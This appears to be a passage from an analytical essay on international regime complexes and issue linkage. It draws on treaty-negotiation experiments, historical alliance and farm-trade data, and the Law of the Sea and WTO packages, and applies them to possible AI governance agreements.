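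Both weaker and powerful states use these tactics. Developing countries that had lost the argument over patents at the World Trade Organization turned to bodies such as the World Health Organization, which made statements about balancing patents against public health. The countries then used these statements to negotiate exceptions in the trade rules.

Overlap can damage monitoring. In elections, governments that expected criticism invited friendly observers, and competing observer groups concentrated on capital cities, where the press was, rather than the countryside. However, Judith Kelley, who studied these missions for the same collection, suspects that fewer governments would have admitted any observers if the United Nations had been the main provider.

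Exit is the more serious concern for robustness. A state loses less by leaving a regime if it can get similar benefits from a parallel one, so the overlap that helps a regime complex survive a departure also makes departures more likely. Overlap also makes it harder to tell which institution is responsible when something goes wrong. Davis suggests that overlap can also strengthen commitments, because a state that breaks one agreement may damage its reputation in all the others.

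Alter and Meunier caution that forum shopping may be less common than scholars assume. They also expect overlap to matter little where states broadly agree, because governments will coordinate their rules. It is therefore hard to attribute poor results to fragmentation, since disagreement among states can cause both.

Biermann and colleagues sort fragmentation into three types. In the synergistic type, nearly all countries belong to one core institution and the others fit closely around it, as with the ozone treaties. In the cooperative type, the institutions are loosely connected and some important states stay outside the core, but open conflict is rare. In the conflictive type, the institutions have incompatible principles and major states back different ones. Biermann and colleagues conclude that moderate fragmentation can bring significant costs and benefits, while high fragmentation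 is likely to reduce performance. But they define the conflictive type partly by disagreement among major states, and merging the institutions would not by itself end that disagreement.

### Division of labour and deference

Conflicts between overlapping institutions can ease over time. A government that belongs to two of them can be hurt when they clash, because a victory in one may damage something it values in the other. Such governments have a reason to adjust both institutions, even if they disagree about how, and this can produce an unplanned division of labour in which each institution handles a different part of the subject. Such a division emerged after bitter disputes over trade in genetically modified crops and patents on AIDS medicines.

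Institutions also sometimes defer to one another even when no treaty ranks them. The UN Security Council accepted counterterrorism rules set by the Financial Action Task Force, a specialised body on illicit finance. When East Asian governments built regional lending arrangements that overlap with the International Monetary Fund, they made sure the arrangements followed the Fund's rules.

Deference between institutions reduces the number of conflicting rules, and a division of labour leaves governments fewer alternative institutions to choose from. Governments face steady pressure to comply and do little forum shopping in a regime complex that has both, such as international financial regulation. They change their policies much less in one that has neither, such as the protection of biological diversity. One exception is the euro-area crisis, where the institutions involved overlapped and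 had no clear ranking. Governments still changed their policies more than this reasoning predicts, because governments made the institutions work together.

States can also deliberately reorganise a field with many overlapping institutions. *Ordering global governance complexes*, a history of the institutions for civil aviation, examines how states can reduce conflict by merging or dissolving institutions or by changing their mandates.

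Such order makes governance less adaptable. If every institution defers to a leading one and talks there stall, dissatisfied states have nowhere else to take the issue, and in time they may build a competitor. Order can also emerge slowly. According to Raustiala and Victor, reconciling the rules of the international crop gene banks with the newer property rights took about a decade. Institutions' incentive to adjust to each other's rules depends on shared membership. Two rival blocs, each with its own institution and no members in common, would suffer little if their rules clashed.

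### Simon's watchmakers

There is also a more general argument for building things in parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) illustrates it with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora first makes units of ten parts that hold together, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten larger units into a watch. This takes 111 small assemblies, but an interruption undoes only the assembly he is working on.

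Suppose a watchmaker has a 1 per cent chance of getting a call each time he adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he completes 1,000 steps in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99^1,000, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs only ten steps at a time without a call, which has a probability of 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent.

Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. In *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computing course at MIT, Saltzer (1996) corrects a mistake in the last step of Simon's calculation and gets about 2,000. If p is the chance of an interrupting call per part, completing a unit of k parts takes on average ((1 − p)^−k − 1) / p steps, including repeated work.

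| Chance of a call per part | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 2.3 million | 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |

When calls are very rare, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora has to join the units as well as make them. The advantage of modules therefore depends on how often the work is interrupted. For treaty negotiators, an interruption might be an election, a war or a technical advance that makes the draft obsolete. A fast-moving technology brings more interruptions, which favours small agreements that states can finish between them.

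Simon warned against taking the numbers in his watchmaker parable seriously when he applied it to biological evolution, and the same caution applies to diplomacy. Diplomats keep their drafts when they adjourn, so they do not usually have to restart an interrupted package from nothing, though a single undertaking allows any party to reopen what seemed settled.

### When treaties are loosely enough tied

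Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside each part. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. *Complex systems* (2011) describes the resulting modularity as the ability to treat a subsystem as a unit that works in roughly the same way whatever changes elsewhere. Hora, the watchmaker in Simon's parable, would gain nothing from making units separately if each one fell apart whenever a neighbouring unit did.

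The bans on landmines and chemical weapons clearly meet this condition, since the chemical inspections do not depend on anything in the landmine treaty. Other treaties would be legally separate but still depend on each other. For example, a cap on the computing power used to train AI systems might rely on chip-shipment records collected under a trade agreement, and inspectors would lose that evidence if the trade agreement lapsed.

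A module must also be useful by itself. Hora's ten-part unit is stable, but it does not tell the time. Similarly, a treaty that requires states to declare their large data centres could last for decades without making anyone safer if states never agreed to the limits it was meant to support.

Companies can also create ties between treaties that do not appear in the texts. *Complex systems* objects to Simon's picture of neatly nested subsystems because unions and business lobbies belong to no single subsystem. One lobby group, for example, may influence both a government department and a health-care company's strategy. Similarly, a firm that operates under several treaties can press for concessions in one in exchange for cooperation in another.

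Even treaties with no such ties can fail together if they are exposed to the same shock. Suppose ten treaties each have a one in ten chance of collapsing over a decade. If the causes are independent, the chance that all ten collapse is one in ten billion. If a breakdown in relations between the same two powers would end all ten, and nothing else could end any of them, the chance is one in ten. On average one treaty collapses in both cases, but in the second case modularity gives no protection against losing all ten at once.

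The boundaries between modules may also be in the wrong place. Saltzer notes that the right division of a system can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones, and asks whether Simon's reasoning still holds when technology changes too quickly for good designs to evolve. Separate treaties on training AI systems and on using them would make sense only as long as developers finish training a system before they put it to use. If systems kept learning while in use, the two treaties would regulate the same activity, and a change to either would affect the other.

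## Experiments and statistics on linked agreements

Theorists disagree about how often linking issues helps, and researchers have tested parts of this disagreement in two ways. Some have people bargain in a laboratory under different rules and pay them according to the result. Others use records of real negotiations to compare those in which governments combined issues with those in which they did not.

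### One issue at a time or all together

Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Negotiation in small groups*, had groups of three negotiate over three issues, each with five possible settlements. Groups discussed the issues either together, as a package, or in sequence, and decided either by majority or by unanimous consent. Groups that took the issues in sequence were less likely to find agreements that benefited all three members. Those that combined a sequence with majority rule did significantly worse than groups in any other condition.

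One possible reason is that majority votes on single issues block the trades that the bargaining models describe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three members each have a different favourite issue, and getting the settlement they want on it is worth +9 to them and −3 to each of the others. If every member gets their favourite, each gains 9 − 3 − 3 = 3. If the group votes on one issue at a time, the two members who lose from each favourite can vote it down, and everyone gets nothing. Under unanimity, a member can refuse to settle one issue until the others promise something on the next, which restores some of the trade even when issues are decided in sequence.

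Treaty talks are closer to unanimity, because no state is bound without its consent. The worst combination in the experiment is therefore more like an international organisation that votes by majority on one item at a time than like a treaty conference.

Weingart, Bennett and Brett (1993), in *The Impact of Consideration of Issues and Motivational Orientation On Group Negotiation*, studied negotiation in groups of four. In their first study, with a sample of 84, groups that considered the issues simultaneously got better outcomes and were more likely to reach an agreement. A cooperative rather than individualistic attitude also improved outcomes. In the second study, members of cooperative groups trusted each other more and argued less.

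The evidence is mixed. Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman (1988), in *Group negotiation*, expected groups that followed an explicit agenda to earn less, but found no support for this. All three experiments end when the group reaches a deal or fails to, so they bear on whether an agreement is concluded but cannot show whether a package lasts longer than separate deals.

### Threatening trade to protect a public good

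A more coercive use of linkage is to threaten to withdraw one form of cooperation to get another. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club", whose members would limit emissions and put tariffs on countries that did not. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would accept the tariffs without retaliating. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, thought a promise not to retaliate would lack credibility, so they built a game in which outsiders do retaliate. A global public good, such as a stable climate, benefits every country whether or not it has contributed to it.

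Five players each hand in a red card to contribute to the public good or a black card to keep the money. Every red card pays 2 tokens to each player, and a black card pays 5 to its owner. A player therefore loses 3 tokens by contributing, although everyone gets 10 if all contribute and 5 if nobody does.

Players also earn tokens from trade. If the group keeps trade separate, every player receives the full gains from it, whichever card they play. If the group links trade to contributions, contributors trade freely only with contributors, and non-contributors only with each other. Each trading partner is worth 1 token in half the treatments and 3 in the other half. With the smaller gains, a player earns the following in each round.

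| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade separate, player contributes | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Trade separate, player keeps the money | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Trade linked, player contributes | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Trade linked, player keeps the money | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

Without linkage, keeping the money always pays 3 more than contributing. With linkage, a player gets 14 for contributing and 13 for keeping the money if all four others contribute. The linked game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which either everybody contributes or nobody does. A player who contributes alone gets only 2.

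Linkage can work in this model only if free trade with all the other countries is worth more than the net cost of contributing. That cost is 3, and the trade is worth 4 when trade gains are small and 12 when they are large. Even then, a country benefits from joining only once enough others have joined. The tipping point is half the number of other countries, plus the net cost of contributing divided by twice the value of one trading partner. With small trade gains this is 2 + 3/2 = 3.5, so all four others must join. With large gains it is 2 + 3/6 = 2.5, so three must. Since the tipping point is always above half the number of other countries, a country that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will find it safer to stay out.

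Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 600 undergraduates at two German universities and paid them 4 cents a token. The instructions did not mention trade or public goods. Each group played five rounds without linkage and then voted four times on whether to link, playing five rounds after each vote. In the unilateral treatments, a single vote for linkage imposed it on the whole group. In the multilateral treatments, linkage took effect only if enough players voted for it to pass the tipping point, which took three of the five players when trade gains were large and four when they were small. Those who voted for it then had to contribute in all five rounds, while the others could still choose. Each treatment had 20 groups.

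| Treatment | Groups linking after first vote | Groups linking after last vote | Players contributing in linked groups, first vote | Players contributing in linked groups, last vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, large trade gains | 80% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| Multilateral, large trade gains | 50% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Unilateral, small trade gains | 100% | 75% | 58% | 72% |
| Multilateral, small trade gains | 40% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

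When one player could impose linkage, groups linked early, but the linkage often failed. With small trade gains, all 20 groups tried linkage, and fewer than half got everyone to contribute. After the first vote, these groups earned an average of 10.8 tokens a round, down from 11.3 before linking. Groups that linked through an agreement with a threshold earned the maximum of 14 tokens, but more than half the groups under that rule had not yet linked.

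In 15 of the 18 cases where unilateral linkage failed, the group either kept failing or gave linkage up, whereas groups that had voted linkage down under the multilateral rule often adopted it later. Those groups lost some rounds of cooperation while waiting for enough support, but a failed unilateral attempt usually harmed cooperation in later rounds too. When trade gains were large, the two rules did about equally well on average because groups also lose by delaying, though the worst-performing quarter of groups still did better under the multilateral rule.

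In a further pair of treatments, the group needed the same majority to link, but nobody who voted for linkage had to contribute. These treatments did no better than letting one player decide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, the published version of the work, conclude that linkage needs a majority to both agree and commit. Majority support alone was not enough because players needed to know what the others would do.

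A government that cuts off chip exports to push others into accepting AI safety rules is in much the same position as the single voter. It can act years before a treaty could, but it risks ending up with neither the rules nor the trade. The experiment probably understates that risk in one way, because real trade relations may take longer to repair than those in a game. It probably overstates the risk in another, because Barrett and Dannenberg guaranteed every player the gains from trade as long as the group kept trade separate, while a real trade agreement can fail even when it isn't linked to anything else.

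### Pledges without penalties

In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested a much looser arrangement, modelled on the Paris Agreement. Countries name their own contributions and others comment on them, but no trade or other benefit depends on the result.

The researchers put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five. Each student had 5 cheap chips worth 10 cents each, 15 expensive ones worth €1 each, and a fund of €19 that they could not contribute. Each contributed chip paid 5 cents to every member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points, to zero at 100.

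A student who adds an expensive chip beyond the fiftieth gives up €1 and gets back 5 cents plus a reduction in expected loss worth 40 cents. The group of five gets €2.25 in total, so everyone gains if all contribute, but each student would rather the others paid. Each student ends with €24 if all contribute everything and €14.50 if nobody contributes.

Each group set a target, its members made non-binding pledges, and then they contributed in two stages. In three of the four treatments, members also graded one another from 1 to 6, as in German schools. Depending on the treatment, they did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades had no effect on pay.

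On average, pledges fell short of targets and contributions fell short of pledges in every treatment. Students who knew that a review would follow the pledges or come at the end proposed targets about 13 chips higher than students who faced no review. Contributions changed much less. The largest difference was for groups reviewed at the end, which contributed 19 per cent more than groups without reviews and faced an average 62 per cent chance of the €20 loss, compared with 84 per cent. A gap in contributions at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine if reviews made no difference. Each treatment had ten groups or fewer, and contributions ranged from 25 to 95 chips within the final-review treatment alone, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

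Free riders had more influence than the grades. The 11 most successful groups, which contributed at least 75 chips, had almost no members who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had an average of 1.66 such members. Once the other members saw these low contributions, they cut their own in the second stage.

A system of pledges and reviews would be easy to conclude, since no country has to accept a duty it did not choose. The experiment suggests that such a system is less effective once concluded, and that the ambition of the stated target is a poor guide to its effect. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that reviews harm cooperation, and recommend keeping them alongside other measures. They favour separate agreements on particular gases or industries, designed so that each country gains by joining once others have joined. This approach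 is modular, but each agreement needs its own rewards and penalties.

### How far students resemble states

Cooperation is harder outside the laboratory than in these games, where the players were alike, knew their payoffs exactly, and could see what everyone had done. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that countries made their climate pledges in different terms, some as total emissions and others as emissions per unit of output, which makes the pledges hard to compare. They also note that the temptation to free ride generally grows with the number of countries, and that polluting industries can move to countries that have set no limits.

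Other differences could make linkage easier for governments than for the students in the experiments. The students did not know who their partners were, whereas diplomats often deal with the same people for years and can offer them something in private. The students read a few pages of instructions, while governments have time and staff to work out that a linked agreement with a threshold cannot hurt them. In the multilateral treatments, many students voted against linkage although they had nothing to lose by voting for it. One likely reason is that they expected others to behave in the linked game as they had in the unlinked one.

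The experiment's most doubtful feature, when applied to technology agreements, is its commitment rule. The software made everyone who voted for linkage contribute for five rounds, and no such mechanism exists between states. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that international law binds states to the treaties they have ratified, and that getting countries to join is harder than getting members to comply. This reply is stronger for tariffs, which every trader can see, than for a promise about computing work inside a closed laboratory.

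The rules and payoffs also stayed the same throughout, so these games provide no evidence on how groups adapt when costs change or an agreement needs rewriting. They are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting rates of success. It is reasonable to expect that among governments, as in the games, commitment by a sufficient number will work better than one country acting alone, but not that three-quarters of treaty conferences will end in a linked agreement.

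### Trade offers in alliance talks

Real negotiations avoid the problem of artificial players, but it is hard to find many in which the issues could have been negotiated either together or separately. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) uses military alliances between European states, because governments usually negotiate alliances and trade separately. A state that offers trade concessions to win an ally has therefore chosen to link the two.

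Most collections of treaties contain only those that states signed. Poast therefore searched diplomatic histories for alliance talks that failed. The resulting data set covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, of which 127, or 41 per cent, ended without an agreement. In 1816, for example, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies, Britain asked Spain to open the colonies to trade in return, and Spain refused.

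Poast's doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, uses matching to estimate how trade offers affected alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945. It pairs each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that did not, based on factors such as the number of states at the table, the size of the smallest army, whether the states had common borders, and whether a major crisis was near. It then compares how often the two groups ended in an alliance. Poast reports that a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points.

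This figure is probably too high, because historians may describe a failed negotiation without mentioning every offer. Suppose the histories record trade offers in ten talks, eight of which succeeded. If five other talks included unrecorded offers and failed, the true success rate is 8 in 15 rather than 8 in 10. Allowing for such gaps, the largest effect consistent with the data is 23 points.

Even that is a large effect, but the estimate comes from very few cases. Governments made trade offers in only 12 of the 308 negotiations, and offers of aid in another eight. For 1815 to 1859, the same method gives the opposite result, with a trade offer lowering the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. Apart from chance, the most likely explanation is that before the 1860 free-trade treaty between Britain and France, European governments valued open trade less and suspected Britain's motives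 for promoting it. If so, the later results fit the bargaining models, in which adding an issue helps only if the other side wants what is offered.

Since linkage seems to have helped after 1860, governments must have had reasons to offer it so seldom. Voters may have disliked the added concession, and linkage also gave officials a second set of promises to keep.

*Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) offers some evidence about what happens after linked agreements are signed. It examines buffer states, which lie between two states that are at war or have recently fought, such as Poland between the world wars. Their allies have strong reasons to abandon them, so they are a demanding test of whether a treaty holds. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those in other alliances or in none. Third parties also attacked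 them less often, and their allies broke fewer promises.

These results address whether linked agreements survive and what effect they have, which most other evidence on linkage does not. Their weakness is that a state might add trade provisions to a treaty with a neighbour it already valued and would have defended anyway. The provisions would then reflect that state's interest in its neighbour without increasing it.

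### Packages in farm trade talks

In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Davis (2004) studied American attempts between 1970 and 1999 to open the farm markets of Japan and the European Union. Farmers in both places had enough political influence to block most concessions.

An earlier version, Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, describes the data. They include 156 negotiations with Japan and 114 with the EU, and count each product separately. Each ended in no liberalisation, a minor change, or a major one. Davis rated how firmly each negotiation tied agriculture to other sectors, on a scale from 0 to 3:

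- 0: talks on farm products alone.
- 1: talks that covered several sectors but left countries free to settle each at its own pace.
- 2: the Tokyo Round of world trade talks in the 1970s, which ended in separate agreements that countries could pick from.
- 3: the Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994, a single undertaking, together with legal disputes that covered both industrial and farm goods.

The statistical model, an ordered probit, estimates how each factor shifts the chances of the three outcomes. It also controls for American threats, legal rulings, budget pressures and the strength of domestic opposition. Firm linkage made major liberalisation substantially more likely in both Japan and the EU. Davis attributes this to lobbying by exporters of cars and machinery, who press their government to accept the farm reforms when they can get their own gains only if the whole package passes.

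Beef negotiations produced deals both with and without packages. The EU refused to lift its ban on hormone-treated beef in three successive sets of talks, even under American sanctions, but agreed in the Uruguay Round to cut its beef export subsidies by 38 per cent. Japan made its biggest change outside a package, when it gave up its beef quota in 1988 during a legal dispute under the trade rules. Across all products, a ruling that a policy broke those rules was the most important single factor for Japan but had no significant effect on Europe.

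The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of cases. By Davis's percentages, about 21 of the Japanese negotiations and 26 of the European ones were part of the Uruguay Round. These 47 belonged to one bargain, so anything other than linkage that made governments more willing to reform in those years could have affected all of them. The statistical controls reduce this risk, but the finding about firm linkage still depends heavily on a single successful round.

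The outcome Davis measured is also what governments agreed to change, so it is better evidence of what the deal contained than of how governments behaved afterward. Every issue in these packages also concerned trade. A bargain that exchanged chip exports for inspections of AI laboratories would link trade to security, as the alliance offers did, and the evidence on such links comes from about a dozen offers.

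### Missing failures and chosen designs

Failed negotiations rarely enter the data, which affects nearly every statistical comparison of agreements. Suppose governments attempt 100 packages and 100 narrow treaties. They conclude 30 packages, of which 27 last, and 70 narrow treaties, of which 42 last. A researcher who studies only concluded agreements will find that 90 per cent of packages last, compared with 60 per cent of narrow treaties. As a share of all attempts, the figures are 27 per cent and 42 per cent. The second pair of figures describes the choice negotiators face at the start, but it does not show which approach is better, because a package that lasts may accomplish more than a narrow treaty that lasts.

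If Poast had relied on signed treaties, the data would have left out 41 per cent of the European alliance negotiations, and comparing success rates would have been impossible. Searching the histories helps, but it cannot recover talks that governments considered and never began.

The second problem is that governments choose a design to fit the difficulty of the issue. Suppose easy talks succeed 80 per cent of the time and hard ones 20 per cent, and linkage would add 20 percentage points to either. If governments link issues only in the hard talks, the linked talks will succeed 40 per cent of the time and the others 80 per cent, so linkage will seem to do harm although it helps. The bias can also go the other way. If governments add issues only when the main deal is nearly done, linkage will seem to work even if it has no effect.

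Matching corrects for differences that a researcher can record, such as the size of an army, but not for how badly a government wanted the alliance. Research on farm trade has a similar problem. Davis argues that governments that care about their reputation will settle a dispute before the judges rule, leaving the most stubborn cases to reach a verdict. The weak effect of rulings in Europe may therefore partly reflect which disputes reached a verdict.

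Experiments avoid both problems when they compare groups that the researchers assigned to different rules. After the last vote in the multilateral treatment with small trade gains, every player in the linked groups contributed, compared with a quarter of players in the unlinked groups. But those groups had chosen whether to link, and players willing to vote for linkage may have been more willing to cooperate in the first place. Comparing that treatment with the one in which a single vote imposed linkage avoids this problem and shows a smaller difference.

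## Two deliberate packages: the law of the sea and world trade

The statistical case for packages relies heavily on one negotiation, the Uruguay Round of trade talks. That round and the conference that wrote the law of the sea convention are the clearest examples of governments deliberately bundling issues. The agreements they produced both came into force in the mid-1990s, so there are three decades of evidence on how well they have held up.

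### What governments traded at the sea conference

When the sea conference opened in 1973, governments had already failed twice, in 1958 and 1960, to agree how far a country's territorial waters extend. According to the United Nations, delegates negotiated the issues as a package because they saw the problems of the ocean as closely connected. They also doubted that rules on such important matters would last if a majority imposed them on a minority, so they agreed not to vote on substance until every effort at consensus had failed.

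The central exchange concerned straits. Most coastal states wanted to extend territorial waters from the traditional three miles to 12, which would put more than a hundred straits inside territorial waters. The United States and the Soviet Union, whose navies used those straits, agreed in return for a guaranteed right of passage through them. Coastal states also gained control of the fish and oil within 200 miles of their shores, while foreign ships kept the freedom to cross that zone. Developing countries, few of which could mine the deep seabed themselves, won a promise that an international authority would manage it for everyone's benefit.

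Reservations would have undone these exchanges, because a coastal state could have kept its 200-mile zone while opting out of the passage rules that the naval powers had received in return.

The conference negotiated partly in committees and smaller groups. Committee chairmen drafted single texts and revised them only when a change had wide support, and in 1977 seven groups each took on one of the hardest remaining issues.

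### Twelve years over one chapter

Consensus broke down over seabed mining. The 1982 text let the new International Seabed Authority limit production and obliged mining companies to sell their technology to the Authority's mining arm. The Reagan administration rejected these terms and also objected that other states could later change the mining rules without American consent.

A United Nations record of the debate shows that some delegates proposed that such changes should bind nobody until every party had ratified them, which would have given each party a veto. The final text let three quarters of the parties bind the rest. That made the rules easier to adapt but made joining riskier for a state with large mining interests.

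The United States asked for a vote, and the convention passed by 130 to 4 with 17 abstentions. Israel, Türkiye and Venezuela joined the United States in voting against it, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union were among those that abstained. Despite the large majority, the convention did poorly on the test of conclusion because several of the states best able to mine the seabed stayed out. Nearly all of the 60 ratifications that brought it into force came from developing countries.

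By the early 1990s those countries faced an Authority with few members able to pay for it. Low metal prices had also made mining unattractive, so they would lose less by conceding. In July 1994, four months before the convention took effect, governments adopted an agreement that officially implemented the seabed chapter but substantially rewrote it. It dropped the production limits and compulsory technology sales, gave the main economic interests the power to block decisions in the Authority's council, and removed the special procedure for changing the rules. Any state that now joins the convention also accepts the agreement. Germany joined that autumn, and Japan, France, Britain and Russia had joined by 1997.

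The package adapted, but only after industrial states had stayed out of the whole convention for twelve years because of its mining chapter, although they wanted most of the rest. States then fixed that chapter without reopening the bargain on straits and coastal zones. This was easier because no company was mining yet, so none had income to defend.

### Mining outside the convention

The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on joining. In July 2026 the other members elected Italy to the Authority's council on the understanding that Italy would give up its seat if the United States joined, according to the *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) by IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations.

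The United States has lost little by staying out of the Law of the Sea Convention. Reagan announced in 1983 that it would follow the rules on navigation and coastal zones and expected other states to do the same. Most of those rules now count as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. A package can draw in a reluctant state only if its members can withhold the attractive parts from outsiders, and the convention's members were not going to close the straits to the American navy. Members of an AI agreement could more easily withhold exports of advanced chips.

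The United States has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. President Trump ordered faster licensing under it in April 2025, and in January 2026 NOAA, the American ocean agency, let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit in one step. NOAA reasons in *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) that the Authority regulates mining for parties to the convention and that the United States is not one. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, expects a decision on its application by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Conservation groups, including the Center for Biological Diversity, sued in September over NOAA's handling of the application (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

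At the July meeting that IISD describes, the Authority's members reaffirmed that it alone may regulate mining in international waters, but they could not agree on whether to ask the law of the sea tribunal for an opinion on mining outside the convention. Greenpeace alleged that the company's subsidiaries had collected data under the Authority's exploration contracts, and that this data had supported the American application. Two contractors have meanwhile taken the Authority to the tribunal over its inquiry into whether they were complying with their contracts. If Greenpeace is right, a firm can benefit from a package and then take its business to a state outside it.

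The Authority's slowness has made the American route more attractive. It adopted rules on exploration between 2000 and 2012 but has not finished its rules on commercial mining, and contractors say this gap is why they have cut their exploration spending. NOAA went from a proposed rule to a final one in about six months, although it received more than 24,000 hostile comments, most of them copies of a few texts. Whether the Authority has failed the adaptation test depends on what one wants from it. For the 46 countries that favour a pause or moratorium until scientists know more, delay does no harm as long as everyone waits.

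States have found it easier to add agreements to the convention than to finish its mining code. The latest agreement, which protects marine life on the high seas, took nearly two decades of talks (IISD) and entered into force on 17 January 2026 (United Nations). It reached 100 parties in September (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026), and Nigeria joined in November (allAfrica, *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN*, 2026). The parties will hold their first conference in January 2027. Türkiye, which voted against the convention in 1982, states in a declaration under the new agreement that the agreement does not change its position as a non-party to the convention (Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database).

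The convention has done well on the survival test, since no party has ever withdrawn. It has also changed behaviour at sea. Some governments once claimed full territorial waters out to 200 miles, but most coastal states now claim 12 miles of territorial waters and a 200-mile economic zone. The effect is weaker where a powerful party dislikes the outcome. China rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, but stayed in the convention. The effect of the mining rules is still unknown because no one has mined the international seabed commercially.

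### How the Uruguay Round became all or nothing

Trade negotiators first tried the modular form in the Tokyo Round, which produced separate codes on subjects such as subsidies and technical standards, but most developing countries did not join them. For the Uruguay Round, negotiators switched to a single undertaking, which required members to accept almost all the agreements together. Because the same organisation used both forms within twenty years, the two rounds allow an unusually close comparison.

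The United States, Europe and Japan wanted rules on patents, copyright and trade in services, where their firms were strong. Developing countries accepted them. In return, rich countries promised to end their quotas on clothing and textiles over ten years and to limit farm subsidies, and Japan and South Korea opened their rice markets slightly. Developing countries also valued a stronger system for settling disputes, because it would protect them from penalties the United States had been imposing on its own authority.

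The United States and the European Community helped close the deal by making clear that they would leave the 1947 trade agreement and join its successor. A country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. This coercive linkage may have led some countries to sign a package that left them worse off than the old rules had, though others gained in every area.

The single undertaking clearly did better than the Tokyo codes at producing an agreement, since all the participants ended up under the same rules, but it took a long time. According to figures that Cihon and colleagues cite, 19 countries needed 8 months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent in 1947, while the Uruguay Round took 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent among 125 parties. They use the comparison to show that negotiations get harder as participation and stakes rise.

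The figures are weaker evidence about the effect of bundling. Nineteen countries form 171 possible bargaining pairs, and 125 countries form 7,750, or about 45 times as many. Yet the talks among 125 countries lasted only 11 times as long as those among 19, and they covered far more than tariffs. The Tokyo Round, with 102 countries and a menu of codes, also took about six years. A treaty conference on a fast-moving technology would have to expect delays of that order whether it negotiated a single package or separate agreements, unless it kept the number of countries small.

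The trade rules became more effective mainly because of changes to dispute settlement. Under the old agreement, a government that lost a case could block the ruling. After 1995, a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. Members have since brought more than 600 cases, over matters from bananas to genetically modified crops, and losing governments have usually changed their policies at least in part.

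This chapter has since partly failed, while the rest of the package has stayed in force. The United States refused to approve new judges for the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can now freeze the case by appealing. The European Union, China and other members replaced the body among themselves with a separate arbitration agreement, using a module to repair part of the package. In 2025 the United States also raised tariffs far above the ceilings it had accepted, and it remains a member. Its partners answered with some tariffs of their own but did not suspend the patent or services rules, though in theory the threat of such wider punishment makes linked agreements attractive.

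### The Doha Round and the turn to narrower deals

Members of the new World Trade Organization (WTO) launched another single undertaking at Doha in 2001 and planned to finish by 2005. The talks covered farm trade, industrial tariffs, services and fisheries subsidies, among other subjects. They broke down in July 2008, largely over how freely developing countries could raise tariffs when farm imports surged, and ministers stopped reaffirming the round in 2015.

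By the Doha Round, more countries had enough influence to refuse a deal than in 1994, and China had become a major exporter. Refusing was also less risky, because a government that rejected the Doha package kept everything it had gained in 1994, whereas one that rejected the Uruguay package risked losing its existing market access. This suggests that the single undertaking worked in the Uruguay Round partly because the governments with the largest markets could threaten to leave, and that the rule is much weaker without that threat.

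Members then concluded pieces of the Doha agenda separately. They agreed in 2013 to simplify customs procedures, and in 2022 to ban subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing of overexploited stocks. The fisheries agreement came into force in September 2025. It left out the harder question of subsidies that make fleets too large, and it will lapse after four years unless members agree on fuller rules or decide to keep it. Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) predicts that full negotiations will restart in 2027, with subsidies for distant-water fleets a likely point of dispute. Such a clause ties a narrow agreement to the wider negotiations, since unless members decide to keep the agreement, its survival depends on a deal they have failed to reach since 2001.

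The Information Technology Agreement of 1996, which covers a fast-moving technology, is the most successful of the narrow deals. Twenty-nine governments promised to abolish tariffs on computers, chips and telecoms equipment if enough others joined to cover about 90 per cent of world trade in these goods, and enough did within months. Each participant changed its own tariff schedule, which no other member could prevent, and applied the lower tariffs to all members, including those that had not joined. The 90 per cent condition kept the number of free riders small, much as the threshold did in the linkage experiments.

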